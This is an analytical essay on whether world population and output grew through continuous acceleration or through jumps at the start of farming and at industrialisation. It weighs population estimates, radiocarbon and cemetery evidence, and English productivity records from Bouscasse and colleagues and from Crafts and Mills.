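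Detailed knowledge of what people produced and consumed can also make the break look less sharp. Howes mentioned the economic historian Gregory Clark's comparison of what English workers' wages could buy. Living standards fell after the Middle Ages and passed their medieval level only in the nineteenth century, if measured by the goods that a farm labourer of the time would have wanted. They improved steadily from about 1500 if measured by what a middle-class American buys today. The same wages can therefore suggest a late break or a gradual improvement, depending on which goods are used to measure their value.

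Christiano's preference for counting in doublings suggests a further test. On the estimates he used, world product doubled once between about 1000 and 1600 and twice between 1600 and 1900. If techniques, institutions and energy use changed at an even pace per doubling, the later period should contain about twice as much change as the earlier one. Most historians would probably say it contains far more, with the spread of steam power, factories, railways and organised science. But most of these changes began in a few countries whose economies grew much more than the world total, so a fair test would count doublings in those countries. There is also no agreed way to measure how much a society's techniques or institutions have changed.

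## What do estimates for the time before 1700 show, including the start of farming?

The two hypotheses make different predictions about the farming era. If growth accelerated continuously, the world's population should have grown faster around 1500 CE than around 3000 BCE, because there were far more people by then. If the growth rate changed only in a few jumps, it should have risen when people adopted farming and then stayed roughly constant over the long run until industrialisation. Testing these predictions requires population estimates for periods with very few censuses.

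### Where the early figures come from

Researchers can estimate an ancient population from the genes of living people, from archaeological remains, or by educated guesswork. Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, compared six sets of world estimates and found that all relied on guesswork, because the other two methods can't yet cover the whole world over many millennia.

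The most influential guesses come from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). Kremer took his figures for 10,000 BCE to 1900 from it. For the time before 10,000 BCE, McEvedy and Jones relied partly on how densely gorillas live today, and they joked that they had occasionally "pulled figures out of the sky". Garfinkel tried to trace Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE. As far as he could tell, they all go back to a "single speculative paragraph" in a book published decades earlier. Those figures cover about four fifths of the years since 10,000 BCE.

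Other sets of estimates offer little independent support. Roodman notes that they rarely differ by more than 30%, but attributes this mainly to scholars copying and adjusting one another's numbers, and partly to ancient censuses and studies of how many people a given kind of farming can feed. According to Newberry, HYDE, a database built for climate modelling, is essentially the same as McEvedy and Jones for most of the period it covers. The demographer Jean-Noël Biraben said that he had collected published figures for each country, drawn a curve through them and extended it into the past. Another demographer, John Durand, gave most of the economist Colin Clark's estimates a D, which meant that Clark had simply assumed a growth rate. We can't use numbers like these to test whether the growth rate was constant.

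The figures for the hunting era are less reliable. Most come from Edward Deevey, the ecologist who drew the three waves. Birchenall (2007), in *Population and Technology*, points out that Deevey assumed people had spread over an ever larger area and lived ever closer together within it. Together, these assumptions make estimated growth accelerate regardless of what really happened. Deevey later wrote that his treatment was not "very professional".

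Hanson's newer estimate is half a million people in about 750,000 BCE. Roodman checked its source and found that the area and density given there multiply to 9.65 million, about twenty times as many. If the larger number were right, the population would have had to shrink by more than half to reach the usual estimate of 4 million in 10,000 BCE, and Hanson's steady hunting mode would lose one of its three data points.

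The early population estimates also look too smooth. In Kremer's figures, as Birchenall notes, the world's population falls only once before modern times, after the Black Death, although archaeological and genetic evidence suggests many large fluctuations. Estimates of how random growth was are therefore probably too low if they rely on these figures.

### What the accepted figures show

In Garfinkel's regressions on these figures, described in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, the exponent B is clearly below 1, but it is clearly above zero only once the data extend to about 1750. With data up to 1700, the plausible range for B ends at about 0.5. This counts against Kremer's simplest theory, but Roodman's estimate of 0.55 is only just above the range. The figures can therefore barely distinguish constant growth from the milder acceleration that Roodman estimated.

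The earlier acceleration he found by weighting intervals by their length came almost entirely from 10,000 to 5000 BCE. He also compared an exponential curve with a hyperbola in which B equals 1. The exponential fitted better from 5000 BCE until a couple of centuries before the industrial revolution, but the two fitted about equally badly once he included 10,000 BCE.

Thirteen years earlier, Birchenall had found much the same with a series that went back a million years. He saw no evidence of hyperbolic growth in the data up to 1500, but he couldn't reject it in the data up to 200 BCE. Growth had slowed between those dates. If the trend before 200 BCE had continued, the population would have reached its present size by about the year 1000. Birchenall also found that three constant growth rates fit the whole series remarkably well: 0.0004% a year until 10,000 years ago, 0.05% until 300 years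 ago and 0.7% since then.

Doubling times show why the first interval matters so much. McEvedy and Jones estimate the population at about 170 million in the year 1. The other figures here are Kremer's.

| Period | Population | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 5000 BCE | 4 to 5 million | 15,500 years |
| 5000 BCE to 1 | 5 to 170 million | 980 years |
| 1 to 1500 | 170 to 425 million | 1,130 years |

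At face value, this looks like a jump, because growth becomes about sixteen times faster after 5000 BCE and then slows a little. The typical population in the second period was about six and a half times that in the first, so growth should have become only six and a half times faster if B were 1, and not quite three times faster if B were 0.55. The interval that produces the acceleration in Garfinkel's weighted regression is also the best evidence in the whole series for a farming revolution.

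But it depends on the guess that 5 million people were alive in 5000 BCE. If there were 15 million, the three doubling times would be about 2,600, 1,400 and 1,130 years, which looks like gradual acceleration. The 5 million figure traces back to one speculative paragraph, so it could easily be off by a factor of three.

### How much depends on the year 1

Instead of running a regression, Christiano compared growth over two long stretches, one early and one late. Suppose growth was fivefold between the year 1 and 1700, and that it had been just as fast during the previous 10,000 years. Those 10,000 years contain 5.9 periods of 1,700 years, so the total growth would be

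5^(10,000/1,700) ≈ 13,000-fold.

If the population had grown by a constant 0.095% or so a year, four million people in 10,000 BCE would have become 52 billion by the year 1, which is impossible. Growth must therefore have been much slower at first and sped up at some point before 1700.

Now suppose that the population only doubled between the year 1 and 1500. The same calculation gives

2^(10,000/1,500) ≈ 100-fold.

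Four million people would have become about 400 million. That is more than twice the usual estimate for the year 1, but not absurd. Christiano accepted that a constant growth rate was then far more plausible.

The two calculations also end at different dates. Between 1500 and 1700, potatoes and maize from the Americas let people in Europe and Asia farm land that had been of little use. Garfinkel considered this a fluke that hides the underlying trend, though he allowed that it could also count as a result of technological progress. Christiano thought that anyone who believes in two revolutions had to say the industrial one began by 1500 anyway, because growth was already speeding up.

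We can see how sensitive the comparison is by multiplying or dividing only the usual population figure for the year 1 by 1.5.

| Population in the year 1 | Doubling time, 10,000 BCE to 1 | Doubling time, 5000 BCE to 1 | Doubling time, 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 2,070 years | 1,110 years | 790 years |
| 170 million | 1,850 years | 980 years | 1,130 years |
| 255 million | 1,670 years | 880 years | 2,040 years |

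Growth speeds up after the year 1 if we use the lowest estimate of that year's population and slows down if we use the highest, whether we start in 10,000 BCE or 5000 BCE. With the usual estimate, it speeds up if we start in 10,000 BCE but slows down if we start in 5000 BCE. All three estimates fall within HYDE's 75% margin of error for the year 1.

Christiano conceded that an error of this size would ruin the comparison. He added that discarding the data for this period also removes one of the main pieces of numerical evidence against continuous acceleration, because growth between the year 1 and 1500 was slower than a smooth hyperbola would predict.

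Some regions have better records than the world as a whole, though Christiano thought only the series for China was worth treating as evidence on its own. On McEvedy and Jones's figures, Song China's population doubled between 1000 and 1200. Europe's grew by roughly 60% between 1000 and 1500, and by roughly 60% again between 1500 and 1700. Christiano doubted that any earlier period had sustained growth like Europe's, and he noted that it was accelerating. Garfinkel replied that Europe was recovering first from a collapse and then from the Black Death, and that other bursts of growth may have been as fast. Song China's was at least as fast, if the figures are right. A region could evidently grow several times faster than the world average for two centuries and then stop, so Europe's growth before 1700 is weak evidence for either a new era or the continuation of an old trend in the world as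 a whole.

### Counting radiocarbon dates

Archaeologists can also track ancient populations without relying on McEvedy and Jones. Living things take in radiocarbon, which decays at a known rate after they die, so a laboratory can date charcoal, bones or seeds by measuring how much is left. Each date is uncertain by decades or more, so researchers spread it over a range of calendar years, then add up the ranges for every dated object from a region. If more people leave more remains, a rise in the total suggests a rise in population.

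The method gives relative numbers only, and several things can distort them:

- Old remains decay or wash away, which makes early populations look too small and growth too fast.
- Archaeologists take many samples from some sites and few from others. As Earth Magazine's *From boom to bust in Neolithic Europe* explains, one team dealt with this by removing duplicate dates from the same site.
- The amount of radiocarbon in the air has varied, so converting measurements into calendar years can create spikes that have nothing to do with people.
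- People who change how they live may leave more or less behind. Farmers with permanent houses and hearths could produce more datable rubbish per person than foragers who move camp.

Christiano worried most about the last problem, because it would be worst just when farming began. Garfinkel gave about a one-in-three chance that radiocarbon data were almost useless for telling the two hypotheses apart.

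### Foragers who grew as fast as farmers

Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2016), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, used 7,900 radiocarbon dates from Wyoming and Colorado, where people lived by foraging throughout the period studied. After correcting for lost remains, they estimated that the population grew by an average of 0.041% a year between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, doubling about every 1,700 years. Without the correction, the figure would be 0.053%. European societies that were farming or taking up farming grew at about the same long-run rate. They concluded that farming can't be directly linked to a lasting rise in population growth.

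| Population | Way of life | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming and Colorado | Foraging | 13,000 to 6,000 years ago | 0.041% |
| North America | Foraging, later some farming | 13,000 to 800 years ago | 0.05% |
| Australia | Foraging | Last 5,000 years | 0.04% |
| World, from HYDE | Mixed | 12,000 to 2,000 years ago | 0.043% |

If prehistoric hunter-gatherer populations grew about as fast as farming populations, that counts against Hanson's version of the jump hypothesis, in which the farming mode grew about 250 times as fast as the hunting mode. Bettinger (2016), in *Prehistoric hunter–gatherer population growth rates rival those of agriculturalists*, found the comparison of growth rates compelling.

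The growth record from Wyoming and Colorado doesn't fit continuous acceleration well either. At 0.041% a year, the population grew about eighteenfold in 7,000 years. With B at 0.55, that rise should make growth about five times faster, yet a constant rate describes the whole period fairly well. However, Kremer's theory applies to everyone who can share ideas, and the foragers in these two states were a small part of such a group. The study therefore tests the effect of farming better than the effect of population size.

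The close agreement with the HYDE figure may be a coincidence. Zahid and colleagues treated that figure as a completely independent check on their method, but although it is independent of radiocarbon, it is mostly the educated guesswork of McEvedy and Jones. Some of the growth in Wyoming and Colorado may also have come from people filling nearly empty land, since they had reached the Americas at most a few thousand years earlier. That explanation can't apply to Australia, where people had lived for tens of thousands of years.

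A growth rate of 0.04% is also far below anything observed among living foragers. *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?* (Tallavaara and Jørgensen, 2020) lists rates of 1.4% to 2% a year for four groups in the twentieth century and 0.26% for a fifth. Tax records show that Sámi communities in northern Norway and Finland grew by 1% to 3% a year during good periods in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries but collapsed at other times, sometimes after complaints of hunger and scarce game. A hundred people growing at 1% a year would number in the billions within 2,000 years, so early foragers must have gone through many crashes.

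Tallavaara and Jørgensen tested whether radiocarbon dates could reveal such cycles. They simulated a population that rose and fell every 50 to 100 years, drew 5,000 dates from it, added realistic errors and summed the results. The summed dates showed the long-run average but not the cycles. They also showed sudden steps in the average, which the researchers had built in by making the simulated environment more productive.

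Birth and death rates can't be inferred from a long-run average, so this is a serious limitation for demographers. It matters less for the dispute about growth, because both hypotheses are about how the number of people the world could support changed over centuries and millennia. The simulation suggests that a large enough jump in that number would show up.

### Surges that faded

Many regional studies find that population surged when farming arrived. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (Downey, Bocaege and colleagues, 2014) compared radiocarbon dates with skeletons from prehistoric cemeteries. A growing population has many children, so a larger share of its dead are young. Both kinds of evidence pointed to faster growth after farming reached Europe, and they were significantly correlated. Cemetery evidence doesn't share the weaknesses of radiocarbon dates, so their agreement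 is one of the better reasons to believe the surge was real.

However, cemeteries are better evidence of births than of deaths. Zahid and colleagues cite an estimate that women had two more children on average after the change to farming. They calculate that about 4.11 births per woman would keep a foraging population growing at 0.04% a year, and 4.15 would double that rate. Two extra births per woman would double the population in less than fifty years if nobody died sooner. Growth that fast never lasted long, so deaths must have risen almost as much as births.

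This also explains how farming populations could surge and still have the same long-run growth rate as foragers. Most of the regional graphs Garfinkel looked at show a huge, brief spike, often followed by a flat or falling population. Average growth over the few thousand years around a spike was similar to the usual estimates for the years 1 to 1500. In *A model of long-term population growth*, Freeman, Gil and colleagues (2024) similarly describe roughly exponential growth on nearly every continent, whatever people ate, and a farming surge in many regions that faded over centuries.

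Roodman said this radiocarbon research was his favourite part of Garfinkel's essay because it suggested that farming had brought distinct accelerations in various regions. The surges support the view that growth came in episodes. But in Hanson's model growth stays faster after farming begins, whereas a surge that fades leaves a larger population without a faster growth rate. The evidence therefore fits the series of S-curves better than the series of exponentials.

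Christiano wasn't persuaded that the spikes marked a change of regime. The supposed turning point was a different event in each region, and the graphs looked to him like the continuous random histories he had simulated.

Surges also happened for reasons other than farming. *Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability* (2024) found population growth cycles lasting centuries on all six inhabited continents between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago. These cycles often matched changes in solar activity, perhaps because a stable climate made food easier to get. Part of that match could be an artefact, since solar activity also affects how much radiocarbon forms in the air. But settlement data supported the European cycle, which the study reconstructed from more than 91,000 radiocarbon dates. Shocks that lasted for centuries and affected several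 continents would support the continuous hypothesis, because they could produce a surge around the start of farming without any change in the underlying process.

Genetic evidence is harder to use. Newberry cites a 2011 study that found population growth became about five times faster after people invented farming. Zahid and colleagues cite other genetic studies that found the main expansions came before farming. These methods estimate effective population size, which is based on a group's genetic variation. A commenter on Garfinkel's essay explained that this measure can fall while the real population rises, for instance when one tribe wipes out another and then multiplies. Garfinkel agreed that such data probably couldn't reveal how total population had grown.

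Birchenall used genetic evidence to argue that most people, perhaps 73 out of every 100, lived in sub-Saharan Africa before farming, yet farming began later there than in other regions that invented it independently. Under Kremer's theory, the largest population should have invented farming first, so this counts somewhat against the usual explanation for continuous acceleration. But the same doubt applies to Birchenall's own estimate, because it relies on effective population size, which is a poor guide to the number of potential inventors.

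### When did "intensive agriculture" begin?

Christiano suspects that researchers date intensive agriculture by the surge it is meant to explain. This concern is more serious for some regions than for others, depending on how farming arrived.

Where people developed farming themselves, it often has no obvious starting date. In northern China, according to *Millets, dogs, pigs and permanent settlement* (2024), the number of sites grew roughly exponentially throughout the Neolithic. Radiocarbon dates from part of the Central Plains suggest rapid growth from 6000 to 5600 BCE, decline from about 5400 to 4400, rapid growth from 3500 to 3000, another decline from about 2800 to 2300, and growth again from around 2000. A researcher could therefore link intensive farming to any of three periods of growth.

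In eastern North America, population growth came before farming, the reverse of what the farming explanation requires. Archaeology's *Study Suggests Population Growth Spurred Plant Domestication* (2016) reports that Brian Codding and Elic Weitzel of the University of Utah reconstructed the population from more than 3,500 radiocarbon dates. It nearly doubled about 6,900 years ago and grew rapidly until 5,200 years ago, but people domesticated local plants only about 5,000 years ago. Growth may have pushed them into farming. That order fits the continuous hypothesis, in which a larger population leads to new techniques, although hunger and crowding would explain it as well as having more inventors would.

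The suspicion is much weaker where farming came from outside. In Scandinavia, crops, livestock and new kinds of settlement appeared about 6,000 years ago, and archaeologists can date them without knowing anything about population. *Estimating the relative importance of demic and cultural diffusion* (2018) notes that the number of radiocarbon dates rises in several Scandinavian regions at about that time, so at least some surges coincided with farming.

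But many of the farmers in these places were immigrants, and migration can raise a region's population quickly without adding to the world total. The clearest evidence that farming and population surges coincided is therefore weak evidence about world growth.

### Slow domestication, quick replacement

Domestication took something like two to three thousand years, much longer than a surge, according to the archaeobotanist Dorian Fuller and his colleagues. Wild wheat, barley and rice drop their seeds when ripe, while domesticated plants hold on to them until harvest, and the researchers followed this change in excavated grains. Farming may not have raised productivity at first. Zahid and colleagues cite a 2011 study by the economist Samuel Bowles, which found that the first farmers' cereals were no more productive than foraging.

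This makes it unlikely that one invention suddenly raised growth, but the change was still fast by some standards. *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis* (2025) calls domestication exceptionally fast in evolutionary terms. Three thousand years is also little more than 1% of the doubling time Hanson estimated for hunters. Domestication looks brief even by Christiano's method of counting doublings, since the whole period from 10,000 to 5000 BCE contains only about a third of one doubling. Slow domestication is a problem for the jump hypothesis only if growth was already speeding up while it happened, and the population figures are too poor to show whether it was.

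Once farmers had a working set of crops and animals, they could take over a region within a few centuries. *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers* (Cortell-Nicolau, Rivas et al., 2025) models foragers and incoming farmers who compete for the same land. The model includes births, extra deaths caused by contact, migration, and foragers who become farmers. When foragers initially outnumbered farmers ten to one, the farmers usually overtook them within about 400 years. The paper also fits the model to radiocarbon dates from eastern Spain, Denmark and the Japanese island of Kyushu, and the model reproduces the main rises and falls in all three. It considers only outcomes in which the farmers survived, so the fits don't show how often farming failed.

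Farming could also take over only after a long delay. It stopped just south of Denmark in about 5200 BCE, stayed there for more than a thousand years, and then spread as far as central Sweden soon after 4000 BCE.

Farming could have caused a revolution in each region and still raised world population only gradually, if regions took it up at different times. Suppose the world has ten regions with equal populations, and each triples within 400 years of taking up farming and then stops growing. During those 400 years, a region grows by about 0.27% a year. If a new region takes up farming every 600 years, the world needs nearly 6,000 years to triple, and its average growth is only about 0.02% a year.

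Farming began independently in about a dozen places at very different times, so something like this probably happened. Regional jumps are therefore compatible with smooth world growth.

*The effect of spatial bottleneck on human eco-cultural range expansion* (2026) models a feedback in which denser populations build up more knowledge, and more knowledge lets the land support more people. The study applied this model to an earlier change in Stone Age culture, but the same feedback might mean that farming, too, could last only above some critical level of population or knowledge, with groups below that level repeatedly returning to foraging. This would support an abrupt change within each region, though nobody has yet fitted the model to the start of farming.

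### Was growth before farming slow, or zero?

Christiano said that the continuous hypothesis would be undermined if population growth before farming was zero, and not merely slow. A hyperbola has some growth however far back it is extended, so growth can't have accelerated smoothly from zero into the farming era. Newberry reads the standard figures as showing a roughly level population before 10,000 BCE, then typical growth of 0.1% a year among farmers. But Newberry adds that the early population surely rose and fell, and that the pattern in the figures doesn't prove anything special happened at the transition.

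Tallavaara and Jørgensen go further and argue that forager populations cannot grow in the long run unless their environment becomes more productive. On this view, their numbers followed the climate, and better techniques began to drive growth only with farming. This is the strongest version of the case for a jump, because growth would have had different causes before and after farming began. But it is hard to reconcile with the spread of people into deserts, the Arctic and the Americas, which took new tools and skills and must have increased the number of people the world could feed.

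The end of the last ice age complicates both accounts. On Deevey's figures, the human population grew about 0.00035% a year on average between one million and 10,000 BCE. The forager population of Wyoming and Colorado then grew more than a hundred times as fast without farming. Zahid and colleagues suspect that the warmer, steadier climate of the last 12,000 years contributed to this growth. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger, in *The Origins of Agriculture as a Natural Experiment in Cultural Evolution*, argue that this change in climate made farming possible. Before then, the air was dry and low in carbon dioxide, which plants need, and the climate changed sharply over short periods. Several separate peoples began to rely more heavily on plants soon after conditions improved.

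If a change in climate set off both faster forager growth and farming, there was a real break around 10,000 BCE, but its cause came from outside the economy. It would then be correct to start Roodman's model at that date, and the model could still be accurate for everything afterwards. The break would also count as the first revolution in the jump hypothesis, but its cause would give no reason to expect a second one.

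## What does the record of industrialisation show?

Industrialisation left far better records than the start of farming did, and Britain's are the best. British manors, churches and employers recorded population, rents and wages for centuries before the first factories, so economists can estimate English growth decade by decade from the Middle Ages onwards. Any jump in growth should be easiest to see in these records.

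### When did English growth begin?

In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published estimates in which British growth rose dramatically during the industrial revolution. Twenty years later Nicholas Crafts and C. K. Harley lowered the growth estimates for about 1760 to 1830, which implies that more growth came before 1760. Suppose, for illustration, that output per person grew by 0.5% a year over those seventy years instead of 1%. If the level in 1830 is the same either way, the level in 1760 must have been about 40% higher.

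To find out how much earlier it began, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimated English productivity from 1250 to 1870. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the paper in 2025. Their method relies on two things that the records show fairly well, wages and population. Because land is fixed, wages fall as the population grows. In logarithms,

wage = constant + productivity − α × number of workers,

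where α is how steeply wages fall. The Black Death of 1348 provides a way to measure α, because it changed the population so much that it probably outweighed everything else that affected wages between the 1340s and the 1360s. This gives an α of 0.70, which means that halving the population raises wages by about 62% even if productivity stays the same.

Between 1300 and 1450 plagues halved England's population and wages rose substantially. The population then recovered and wages fell. By 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, so productivity had hardly changed. During the seventeenth century wages and population began to rise together, which in this equation can happen only if productivity is growing.

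Bouscasse and colleagues allowed productivity growth to change twice. They fixed the second change at 1810, to represent the industrial revolution, and estimated the date of the first from the data, within the range 1550 to 1800. The most likely date was 1600, though in their simplest model the probability that it came before 1680 is only 73%. The table gives average productivity growth per decade.

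| Version of the model | Before 1600 | 1600 to 1810 | After 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour and land only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| With capital added | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| With capital, and land becoming less important after 1760 | 0% | 2% | 5% |

The size of the second change depends heavily on the model. England's population grew very rapidly after 1760 and wages still rose, so either productivity was rising fast or extra workers no longer needed much extra land. Land rents rose only modestly, which points to a reduced need for land. In the preferred version of the model, a 1% increase in land raised output by 0.54% before industrialisation but by only 0.29% in 1860. Coal was the main reason, because steam engines could do work previously done by people and animals, who had to be fed from the land.

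This makes the break in productivity much smaller, but it supports the claim that the causes of growth changed, because the economy came to depend half as much on land. The records of rents and capital used in the model begin only in 1760, so the model holds land's importance constant before then. The change could have started earlier.

The English data also can't distinguish stagnation before 1600 from the very slow growth that the continuous hypothesis predicts. The estimate of zero growth has a 95% range of about −1% to 1% per decade. Kremer's population figures imply productivity growth of about 0.4% per decade between 1200 and 1500, well inside that range.

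Even with these records, estimates differ widely. Gregory Clark estimated that English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues found that it rose 96% between 1500 and 1850, and traced part of the difference to an error in Clark's best-known series.

### A jump, a ramp or several steps?

In *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, Crafts and Mills (2017) looked for changes in output instead of productivity. They used yearly estimates by Stephen Broadberry and his colleagues, which cover England before 1700 and Britain afterwards, and extended them to 1913. They then fitted a constant growth rate to each period between breaks.

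| Series | Before the first rise | After the first rise | After the later rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | −0.15% (1352–1476) | 0.60% (1476–1781) | 2.04% (1781–1913) |
| Industrial output | −0.20% (1352–1446) | 0.67% (1446–1781) | 2.66% (1781–1913) |
| Output per person | 0.03% (1352–1663) | 0.84% (1663–1707), then 0.27% (1707–1822) | 1.03% (1822–1913) |

Total output, which matters most here, began to rise almost two centuries before output per person did. Part of the early rise was recovery from the plague, since Broadberry's figures imply that total output in the 1550s was still about 10% lower than in the early fourteenth century. But by 1700 it had grown to about two and a half times its 1550s level, or by 0.65% a year. At that rate it doubled in little more than a century, while Hanson's farming economies took about 900 years. These British figures made Erdil less sure of a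 discontinuity.

Crafts and Mills chose their break dates by eye, starting from Broadberry's account of the period, and then checked that nearby dates didn't fit better. This carries the usual risk of choosing a break after seeing the data. An earlier study of the same estimates, extended to 2011, allowed two breaks and put them at 1582 and 1853. We would expect dates to differ this much if growth sped up gradually and each method had to assign the change to specific years.

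Crafts and Mills also tried a method that assumes no breaks and lets the trend bend smoothly. Output varies so much from year to year that the growth rates estimated this way had standard errors of about 0.8 percentage points. No change in trend growth, including the one during the industrial revolution, was statistically significant by the usual standard. They thought it would be wrong to conclude that nothing had changed, and preferred the model with breaks, whose standard errors are far smaller. But those errors are smaller mainly because the model assumes a fixed trend between breaks, and the precise steps in the table depend on that assumption.

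A curved trend fitted total output after 1781 better than a constant growth rate did. The fitted equation implies that growth stepped up from about 0.6% to about 1.4% in 1781, climbed to 2.3% by 1857 and then declined. Growth in industrial output followed a similar path and peaked at 3% in 1842. The equation may exaggerate the step in 1781, because it holds growth constant for the three centuries before it. If growth had sped up gradually during the eighteenth century, the equation would still show a step in 1781.

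So British growth sped up at least twice over two to four centuries, rather than in a single jump, and we can't tell from the data whether each change was abrupt or a faster stretch of a gradual rise. From 1600 to the peak in 1857, the change took about 260 years. That is much less than the 900 years a farming economy took to double, so the change was sudden by Hanson's standard. But on these estimates British output doubled nearly four times in that period, so the change was long by Christiano's measure.

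Energy use shows how a ramp like this can arise. Bouscasse and colleagues reproduce the historian E. A. Wrigley's estimates for England and Wales, from which we can calculate each energy source's annual growth rate.

| | 1560–1700 | 1700–1750 | 1750–1800 | 1800–1850 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 1.8% | 1.0% | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| Animals, people, firewood, wind and water | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
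| All energy | 0.7% | 0.6% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| Coal's share at the end of the period | 50% | 61% | 79% | 92% |

Coal use was already growing quickly in the seventeenth century, when people burned it mostly for heat. The growth rate of total energy use more than tripled between the first period and the last, while coal's own growth rate rose by only about half. Much of the acceleration therefore came from coal's growing share of the total. Christiano thought apparent discontinuities arise in this way. This shift gives the jump hypothesis a real mechanism, but it took about two centuries.

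### Similar data, opposite conclusions

World figures are much less reliable than British ones, and researchers disagree about whether they show a break at all. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, fitted one curve to world population from 10,000 BCE to about 1700 and a faster one from then to 2000. The figures before 1800 come from HYDE, the climate-modelling database. In both curves,

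growth rate = (1/T) × (1 + N/M),

where N is population, and T and M are constants. When N is far below M, growth is nearly constant. When N is far above M, growth is roughly proportional to population, as in Kremer's theory.

For the earlier curve, M is 0.39 billion people and T is 2,800 years, the figure given in the text. The abstract's figure of 2,080 years must be wrong, because Yakovenko puts T × M at 1.09 trillion, which matches 2,800 years, whereas 2,080 years would give only 0.81 trillion. With T at 2,800 years, population growth starts at about 0.036% a year, a doubling time of about 1,940 years, and rises slowly. For the later curve, T is 593 years and M is 0.443 billion. The curves cross in 1693, when growth jumps from about 0.09% to 0.39% a year.

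Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, had found no such change. He used two other collections of population estimates and fitted a single hyperbola from 1400 to 1950. Both researchers plotted one divided by the population, so the type of graph can't explain their disagreement. We can find the reason by calculating population and growth on each fitted curve.

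| Year | Population, Yakovenko | Growth per year | Population, Nielsen | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 0.49 billion | 0.08% | 0.42 billion | 0.19% |
| 1600 | 0.54 billion | 0.08% | 0.51 billion | 0.23% |
| 1700 | 0.60 billion | 0.40% | 0.66 billion | 0.30% |
| 1800 | 0.94 billion | 0.52% | 0.94 billion | 0.42% |
| 1900 | 1.81 billion | 0.86% | 1.63 billion | 0.73% |

The two population curves are never more than about 20% apart, and they are equal in 1800. But the first starts higher in 1500 and is lower by 1700, so population rises by only 20% over those two centuries, compared with 59% on the second. Growth then has to increase almost fivefold during the seventeenth century on the first curve, but by only about 30% on the second. Roodman's source gave an uncertainty of 25% even for 1700, so the data are consistent with either reading.

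Yakovenko and Nielsen also differed on where a curve may break. Yakovenko allowed no break before 1693. Nielsen allowed one between 500 BCE and 500 CE, during which growth on his curves fell from 0.25% a year to 0.06%, and another between 1200 and 1400, which he linked to the Mongol conquests, several famines and the Black Death. He insists that growth never took off from stagnation, but he needs three separate hyperbolas to fit the whole record. His work is evidence against a break at industrialisation, but much weaker evidence that one unchanging process produced the whole record.

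Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700 to the industrial revolution and fossil fuels, because carbon dioxide in the air rose in step with population between 1700 and 2000. The timing makes this doubtful. In his own fitted curve, carbon dioxide rises by only about 6 parts per million between 1700 and 1800, which is small compared with its earlier natural variation between about 250 and 285. Half of the rise since 1700 has come since 1987. Coal was important in England by 1700, but the world was burning too little of it to explain a quadrupling of world population growth.

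Nielsen's method can detect an acceleration when the data contain one. Nielsen (2017), in *Changing the Direction of the Economic and Demographic Research*, applied it to Africa and found that around 1870 population switched to a hyperbola about four times as steep. Yakovenko found a change of about the same size for the world. The lack of a visible break in world population doesn't rule out regional jumps, because the total could still look smooth if regions sped up sharply at different times.

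### The dispute over 1500 to 1950

Christiano most trusts the record after 1500, and in the comments under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* he used it to argue against Hanson's three exponentials. A direct changeover from farming to industry should have taken less than a century, but the doubling times of world product shortened over more than three centuries. He thought continuous acceleration clearly described the only period with reliable data, which was another reason to give it the higher prior.

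Garfinkel doubted that the period from 1500 to 1950 could separate the two hypotheses, since growth should have accelerated then under either of them. He also did not expect a transition to look like a sum of exponentials, especially for the world as a whole, because industry spread so irregularly from country to country.

He is right that acceleration during the supposed transition isn't evidence against a transition. But the spread of industry explains only part of the slowness, because growth also took centuries to speed up in Britain, where industry began. British growth never came close to the 4.7% a year that a 15-year doubling time implies. The jump hypothesis therefore fits the record only if the transition was slow even in the leading country. With a transition that slow, it predicts much the same growth for these centuries as continuous acceleration does, so the period does little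 to favour either. The period is mainly evidence against Hanson's plain sum of farming and industry.

The continuous hypothesis doesn't fit perfectly either, since world product in 1820 was higher than Roodman's model predicted. Garfinkel also warned against reading much into the exact shape of the curve, because most population figures for these centuries are still guesses. He noted that even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%.

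Crops from the Americas make the shape even harder to interpret. On Nielsen's curve, world population grew by about 0.27% a year between 1500 and 1800 and by 0.55% over the next century, so the growth rate doubled. If maize, potatoes and other transferred crops caused half of the growth before 1800, growth without them would have been about 0.14% a year, and the later rise would have been fourfold. The break around 1800 therefore looks sharper if we treat the crops as a lucky accident. But if we credit them to better ships and wider trade, which are part of the process that the continuous hypothesis describes, we see one long acceleration. We can't tell from the population figures which treatment is right.

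### Why Britain and not China?

Garfinkel thought that the location of the industrial revolution counted against a theory in which population drives growth. Britain had about 1% of the world's people in 1700. If everyone alive had been equally likely to start the industrial revolution, it would have been about thirty times as likely to begin in China as in Britain.

However, almost any country as small as Britain would have looked like an unlikely place for industry to begin. British inventors also drew on ideas from the rest of Europe, so the relevant population was much larger than Britain's. The general idea of a jump doesn't predict Britain either. Allen's explanation, based on high wages and cheap coal, does predict Britain, but he developed it already knowing where industry began.

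China had a large population and advanced technology for many centuries without industrialising. The energy historian Vaclav Smil considers early Han China, from about 200 BCE, the most inventive society before nineteenth-century Britain. Garfinkel noted that, by one set of estimates, income per person in China in 1000 was about the same as in England in 1700, and he had read that Song China may have made as much iron and steel in 1000 as Europe did in 1700. By the estimates that Crafts and Mills cite, China's income per person had fallen behind England's by 1570.

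Christiano pointed out that China's population seems to have more than doubled between 1700 and 1800, which looked to him like the start of the same acceleration as Europe's. If so, China might have industrialised on its own a few centuries later, and Britain's lead would not need a special explanation.

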